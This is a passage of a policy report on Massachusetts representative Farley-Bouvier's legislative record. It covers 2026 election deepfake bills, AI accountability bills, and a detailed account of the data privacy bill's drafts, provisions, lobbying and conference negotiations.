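On February 11, 2026, House Ways and Means replaced Farley-Bouvier's bill, H.76, with a new draft, H.5093, and the House passed it 154 to 3 the same day. The new draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2026), would fill the biggest gap in her bill by also banning realistic fake images, audio and video of a candidate if the sender means to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It keeps the 90-day window, the actual malice requirement and most of the exemptions, but drops false information about registering to vote from the list of banned subjects.

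The House also voted 157 to 0 to pass H.5094, which would require political ads with AI-generated audio or video to disclose that content at the beginning and end, with fines of up to $1,000. The bill came from the Republican minority leader, Bradley Jones, whose original bill, H.846, went through the Election Laws committee, not Farley-Bouvier's (Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.846* (2025)). The local report *House Passes AI/Election Legislation* (2026) correctly credits her with filing only the first of the two bills.

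House Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Bills Regulating AI Use in Elections* (2026) gives both vote counts. In it, Mariano overstates the bills by describing them as banning "the use of AI in campaign ads 90 days before an election." A campaign could still use AI in its ads during those 90 days if it disclosed the use and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

*As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reported that both bills were still in the Senate on August 26, 2026. By then, the 90-day window for the November election had already opened. Twenty-nine other states had election deepfake laws in effect. Courts had struck down two more, in California and Hawaii, on free speech grounds, so a Massachusetts law might well face a challenge too. Earlier in the year, a Republican candidate for governor had run an Instagram ad with an AI clone of Governor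 Maura Healey's voice.

### AI bills by other members

Two other House bills on the September agenda went to Farley-Bouvier's committee and address some of the same subjects as her work, so they are easy to confuse with it. Representative Francisco Paulino filed H.94, which would create a Chapter 93M of state law titled "Artificial Intelligence Accountability and Consumer Protection." Representatives David Rogers and Andres Vargas filed H.97, which would also create a Chapter 93M, with similar but more detailed rules.

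Both bills cover AI that influences important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and document their systems' limits, and businesses using those systems would have to assess their impact every year. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.94* would also let people appeal a decision. It is less strict on business than H.77 in some ways, since only the attorney general could enforce it and some companies with fewer than 50 employees would be exempt from parts of it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act protecting consumers in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025), or H.97, closely resembles the Colorado law that January criticized.

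The committee heard H.94 and H.97 on September 11, 2025, but it's unclear whether its House members ever voted on them. If they didn't, the bills went to study automatically.

In spring 2026, the House also passed a bill on young people's use of social media. Farley-Bouvier had listed youth safety and mental health among the committee's concerns when she became chair, but her role in the bill is unclear.

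### Her views on AI

Farley-Bouvier is open to AI but not especially impressed by the industry's assurances. At the September hearing she said there were reasons to be excited about AI, then compared it to asbestos, which builders had once treated as a "fire-proofing miracle." She said it took seven decades to get asbestos fully under control, and that lawmakers had to avoid repeating the mistake by balancing innovation with protection for workers and consumers. She also said she was "all-in" on "playing offense on AI," as long as that meant listening to everyone.

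The asbestos comparison is a good argument for regulating AI before every harm is clear. It's less useful for deciding what the rules should be, because asbestos caused one kind of harm that doctors could eventually measure, while AI has many uses and could cause many kinds of harm.

Two weeks earlier, at a briefing on AI and jobs by the Massachusetts High Technology Council, an industry group, she had asked business leaders what they were doing to protect the privacy of workers and students. "Industry seems to be digging in on offense," she said, leaving only "the good government people in the Legislature" to talk about values and protections. The council's president told her that "policies are being developed," according to State House News Service's *Business, Labor and Privacy Issues Converge at AI "Crossroads"* (2025).

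A report presented at that briefing estimated that AI could heavily or completely disrupt 40 to 50 percent of the core skills in jobs such as office clerk and accountant. Farley-Bouvier asked about privacy instead, which fits her view that a privacy law has to come first. She had predicted in 2023 that technology would disrupt the job market, but H.77 would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

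She called the use of deepfakes to manipulate voters "an attack on democracy." Her concerns are mostly about what companies, employers and campaigns do to people with existing AI. Neither these remarks nor her bills address whether more advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether developers could lose control of their own systems. H.77 requires little of AI developers beyond keeping records on the workplace software they sell. The September agenda also included Finegold's S.37, which has the safety of emerging AI models in its title.

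## Taking a data privacy bill through the House and into negotiation

Farley-Bouvier's data privacy legislation has advanced further than any of her AI bills. On June 4, 2026, the House voted 146–0 for a privacy bill that grew out of one she had filed. She is one of six legislators trying to merge it with a bill the Senate passed 40–0 in September 2025. As of early December, they had apparently not agreed on a final text. The bill changed a good deal before the House vote. Her original would have banned the sale of sensitive data, such as health information and immigration status, while the House bill would allow most of those sales if the person consents.

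### Her original bill and its rivals

Farley-Bouvier filed the bill, H.78, on January 15, 2025. The Legislature lists 31 cosponsors, including Bradley Jones, the Republican leader in the House. The bill is based on a model from Consumer Reports and EPIC that limits by default what companies can do with data, so that people don't have to read privacy policies to protect themselves.

H.78 was strict. According to a Massachusetts Legislature summary, it would have covered any business that handled data on 25,000 residents or earned any money from selling personal data. These businesses could have collected only the data they needed to provide their services. They couldn't have sold sensitive data, which the bill defined broadly to include a person's income and their browsing across different websites. People could have sued for at least $15,000 per violation. The violation itself would have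 counted as an injury, so they wouldn't have had to prove any other harm.

H.78 was one of eight broad privacy bills at the April 2025 hearing. Privacy Daily grouped them by the law or proposal they were based on. Moore, Creem and Vargas had each filed a version of the federal proposal that the committee had used for its 2024 bill. Representative Kate Hogan and Senator William Driscoll had based their bills on Connecticut's law. Finegold had combined parts of Californian, Connecticut and European law, and Representative Russell Holmes had used only the European law.

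Industry groups preferred Hogan's bill. Andrew Kingman, a lawyer for the State Privacy & Security Coalition, said Connecticut, Rhode Island, New Hampshire and 15 other states had already adopted its framework. He asked the committee to reject two parts of H.78: the right to sue and the strict limits on collecting data, which resembled Maryland's. When Farley-Bouvier pressed him on the limits, his side objected that Maryland's rule was untested and could, for example, make it harder to send out security patches. "It sounds like we need to work together on data minimization," she replied. The later House drafts dealt with that example by expressly letting companies use data to update products and keep systems secure.

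Farley-Bouvier also had doubts about exempting whole companies on the grounds that an older federal privacy law already covers them. She pointed out that the federal financial privacy law dates from the 1990s, when people were using flip phones.

### What changed before the House vote

Her committee merged H.78 with five other House bills, including Hogan's and Vargas's. In November 2025 the committee's House members approved the merged bill, H.4746, by nine votes to none. House Ways and Means then held it for more than six months. On June 3, 2026, Ways and Means replaced the text of the Senate's bill, S.2619, with its own new draft, H.5472. The House amended that draft and passed it the next day, and the amended text is H.5479. The bill that passed is therefore formally a Senate bill, though it has the same title as Farley-Bouvier's.

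| | H.78 (January 2025) | H.4746 (November 2025) | H.5479 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Data on 25,000 residents, or any revenue from selling data | Data on 100,000 residents, any revenue from selling data, or any sensitive data | Data on 100,000 residents, $100,000 from selling data, or any sensitive data |
| Collecting sensitive data | Only as needed for the service | Only if strictly necessary for a service the person requested | With consent |
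| Selling sensitive data | Banned | With consent, except precise location | With consent, except precise location |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for at least $15,000 per violation | Only against companies with $200 million in revenue and data on very many people | Only against companies with data on very many people |

H.4746, the draft from Farley-Bouvier's committee, was the first version to let companies sell sensitive data with consent. It was confusing on this point because it also allowed companies to transfer sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and a sale is a kind of transfer. Ways and Means resolved the conflict by dropping the "strictly necessary" rule and requiring consent for collection as well.

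Ways and Means also loosened the rule for ordinary personal data. H.4746 would have limited collection to what a company needed to provide the service a person had asked for. H.5472 limited it to what the company needed for the purposes it had disclosed, so a company could collect more data by disclosing more purposes. This is closer to the approach the committee had rejected in its 2024 bill. The House then added a requirement that the purposes match people's reasonable expectations, which should help somewhat.

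The consent rules also got shorter. H.4746 would have required companies to ask for consent separately from their other terms, name the exact types of data, and make refusing as easy as agreeing. H.5472 has none of these requirements, though it still rules out consent buried in terms of use or obtained through manipulative design. Ways and Means also removed a provision that would have let courts bar a company from Massachusetts for flagrant, willful and repeated violations.

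Not every change helped industry. By dropping the $200 million revenue test, Ways and Means exposed more companies to private lawsuits.

House members filed at least two dozen amendments, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. Representative Marjorie Decker's amendment on data minimization may have led to the "reasonable expectations" requirement. Lindsay Sabadosa wanted a stronger definition of consent, and Simon Cataldo wanted the misuse of sensitive data to count as an injury. Both amendments seem to have failed, since the definition didn't change and the final text has no such injury clause.

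The House added an exemption for hospitals, health insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Farley-Bouvier had questioned this kind of exemption in April 2025. These organizations would still have to follow the bill's limits on selling location and other sensitive data. The House also ordered a study of data brokers, including what a registry would cost, whereas the 2024 bill would have required them to register.

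### What the House bill would do

*House No. 5479* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would let people see, correct, delete and download the data a company has about them. They could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling for fully automated decisions about things like housing, insurance and loans. Companies would usually have 45 days to respond to requests. Most of the bill would take effect on July 1, 2027.

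The law would apply to any business that meets at least one of the three tests in the table. Smith (2026), in *House wades in on data privacy*, instead reported that a business had to have both 100,000 people's data and $100,000 in sales, which would cover far fewer businesses. The third test, handling any sensitive data, may matter most because it has no minimum size. Sensitive data includes passwords and private usernames, so the law could apply to a small online shop with a few hundred customer accounts.

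The bill would bar companies from selling anyone's precise location (accurate to within 1,750 feet), even with that person's consent. The ban would protect visitors to Massachusetts as well as residents. During the House debate, Representative Kate Lipper-Garabedian said data brokers had tracked people traveling from other states to Planned Parenthood clinics in Massachusetts and given the data to an anti-abortion campaign.

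The House bill would bar a company from selling a person's data or using it for targeted advertising if the company knows that the person is under 18 or willfully disregards signs of it. The Senate's rule is slightly stricter because it also covers companies that should have known.

The attorney general could sue any company that breaks the law for up to $5,000 per violation, plus damages and other remedies. Individuals could sue only a "large data holder," a company with personal data on more than 2 million residents or sensitive data on more than 200,000. H.4746 excluded companies that met those thresholds only through email addresses, phone numbers and log-ins. The House bill has no such exclusion, so a regional retailer with 200,001 customer accounts could count as a large data holder.

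### One person's health data

Suppose a woman in Pittsfield uses a phone app to track her sleep and her antidepressant prescription. The app has 300,000 users in Massachusetts and also records their locations.

Under the House bill, the prescription and the sleep log would be sensitive data. The company would need her consent to collect them and to sell them. If she agreed to both, it could sell the data to an advertiser, but not her precise location. If she later withdrew her consent, the company would have to stop using the data within 15 days. She could get a list of the companies that had bought it, but she would have to ask each one to delete its copy.

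Under the bill, a Massachusetts resident could sue a company that sold her data without asking if it had sensitive data on more than 200,000 residents, though she might have to show that the sale had injured her. If the company's app had only 50,000 users in the state, she would have to complain to the attorney general and hope the office took the case.

The Senate bill would protect the prescription better. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's text of S.2619, the company could collect that information only if it was strictly necessary for the tracking she had asked for, and couldn't sell it even if she agreed. But the Senate's definition of sensitive data covers information that reveals a health condition or treatment and doesn't mention wellness data, so a sleep log might not qualify. If it didn't, the company could probably sell the log unless she opted out, whereas the House bill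 would require the company to ask first.

She also couldn't sue under the Senate bill, since only the attorney general could. Until June 2027, the attorney general would usually have to give the company 60 days to fix the violation before going to court.

Neither bill would change much about her doctor's record of the prescription, because HIPAA already covers it.

### Why she wants privacy law first

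In her floor speech, Farley-Bouvier called the present "the largest unregulated extraction of information in the history of civilization." She said people's data belongs to them, not to tech companies, data brokers or algorithms that judge them by their location and spending.

Reporters asked her afterward how the bill fit with the House's other technology bills. "Data privacy is the underpinning of all future tech bills," she said. "We have to do data privacy first."

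The House had instead passed its bills on AI in elections and young people's use of social media first. Her argument is strongest for social media, because a platform that has to check users' ages may need to collect identity documents or face scans, which worried critics of the House's social media plan. It is weaker for deepfakes, since limits on selling data wouldn't stop a campaign from faking a video of its opponent. The privacy bill also excludes data that employers collect on workers and job applicants, so it wouldn't replace H.77.

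She also placed the bill in a Massachusetts tradition that began with Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). In 1890 they argued in the Harvard Law Review for a "right to be let alone," mainly because they were worried about newspapers and cameras. They thought people could give up their privacy by consenting to publication, and that those who hadn't consented should be able to sue. The House bill follows them on consent but allows lawsuits only against very large companies.

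Farley-Bouvier defended that limit as a way to protect small local businesses while giving the law "more teeth" against big tech. Representative Andy Vargas said it was "patently false" that the bill would make it harder for small businesses to function. He said the 100,000-person threshold was high and excluded payment data. Small businesses would be safe from private lawsuits, but many would still have to follow the rules because of the sensitive data test, and the attorney general could sue them.

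### Objections to consent and to lawsuits

Civil liberties groups object most to letting companies sell sensitive data with users' consent. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued that putting the burden on individual users, through privacy settings and pop-ups, would not protect privacy well. Crockford's coalition, which includes Planned Parenthood and the LGBTQ group GLAAD, wants the Senate's ban on all such sales. Farley-Bouvier had made much the same point about the burden on individuals at the April 2025 hearing.

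Farley-Bouvier said in June 2026 that the House wanted "a balanced bill" and that clear, informed consent would give people a lot of protection. Asked what that consent would look like for an ordinary user, she said it could be a button, "but it has to be a lot clearer than what we experience now."

The bill partly supports her. It bans manipulative design, requires the attorney general to write rules on it, and generally stops companies from denying service or charging more when someone refuses. But it no longer requires refusing to be as easy as agreeing. People also tend to click through these requests, and someone who agrees to a sale has little control over what the buyer does with the data. On health data in particular, the critics seem to have the better argument.

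Business groups object more to private lawsuits. Kingman had asked the committee not to consider them. Opponents usually argue that class actions push companies to settle over technical violations that hurt nobody. Small businesses and tech companies had also complained that the Senate bill covered too many businesses and restricted data too tightly, Smith reported.

Farley-Bouvier responded by allowing private lawsuits only against the largest data holders. The House bill also subtracts from a class action's recovery anything the attorney general has already won for the same violation, and it drops the $15,000 minimum in H.78. Private suits would instead go through the state's general consumer protection law, under which a person can usually recover actual losses or $25, whichever is more, and a court can double or triple that amount for willful violations. This isn't much for one person,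 so most of the pressure on companies would come from class actions.

Crockford warned that if only the attorney general can sue, companies like Meta will probably treat the law as "a set of suggestions and not a business requirement." *To maximize consumer protection* (Suresh, 2026) also called private lawsuits necessary.

### The conference committee

The House's negotiators were Farley-Bouvier, Majority Leader Michael Moran and David Vieira, a Republican who had cosponsored the House's location privacy bill. The Senate's were Cynthia Creem, Barry Finegold and Patrick O'Connor. Moore was not among them, although the Senate bill began as his S.45, according to Massachusetts Legislature records.

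The six opened the talks with a public meeting of nearly an hour, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Lawmakers look to reconcile competing consumer data privacy proposals*. They went through the two bills section by section, asked staff to reconcile the technical language, and left the harder questions for later. Moran said his staff thought that about 30 percent of the text was similar definitions and the rest had "some differences."

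Farley-Bouvier was more optimistic. She said the differences were small enough for the committee to resolve "in a relatively quick manner," and that lawmakers had held dozens of meetings with interested groups over three years. She also pointed out that the House had put "consumer" in the bill's title.

The main disputes are:

- whether companies can sell sensitive data with consent, or not at all
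- whether they can collect it with consent, or only when strictly necessary
- whether individuals can sue the largest companies
- whether data from sleep, diet and fitness apps counts as sensitive
- which businesses the law covers

The Senate bill would cover businesses with data on 60,000 residents, those with data on 20,000 that get at least a fifth of their revenue from selling it, and any business with reproductive or sexual health data. The House bill's test for sensitive data also includes reproductive health data and would apply to businesses of any size, although the Worcester Business Journal wrote that the bill has no equivalent to the Senate's rule on reproductive health.

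The ACLU's coalition wants to combine the Senate's limits on collecting and selling data with the House's right to sue. The two would fit together without much trouble, but the result would be stricter than either chamber's bill and would include nearly everything industry has lobbied against. Both sides have experienced lobbyists. Kingman's coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, registered him as a lobbyist in Massachusetts in late 2025. Caitriona Fitzgerald, who is lobbying for EPIC, used to be Finegold's chief of staff. EPIC and Consumer Reports (2026) wrote to the six in July, praising parts of both bills and offering to help with a compromise.

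The talks have taken longer than supporters hoped. They had wanted a final bill by July 31, 2026, the scheduled end of formal sessions, according to Action Network's *Get These Bills Over the Finish Line* (2026). The legislature can vote on the bill after that date because it is in a conference committee, an exception that does not cover H.77. But Katzen (2026) reported in *Beacon Hill Roll Call* that neither chamber held a roll call in the week of November 23. In early December, ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* was still asking supporters to press for a right to sue "as the text is finalized."

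A separate conference committee on school cellphones and social media had reportedly reached a deal by December 1, according to Fight for the Future's *Reports suggest MA lawmakers came out of closed door negotiations* (2026). If that deal becomes law first, Massachusetts will have rules for young people's social media accounts before it has a general law on what platforms can do with their data. The privacy negotiators have until early January 2027, when the session ends and both versions of the bill die.
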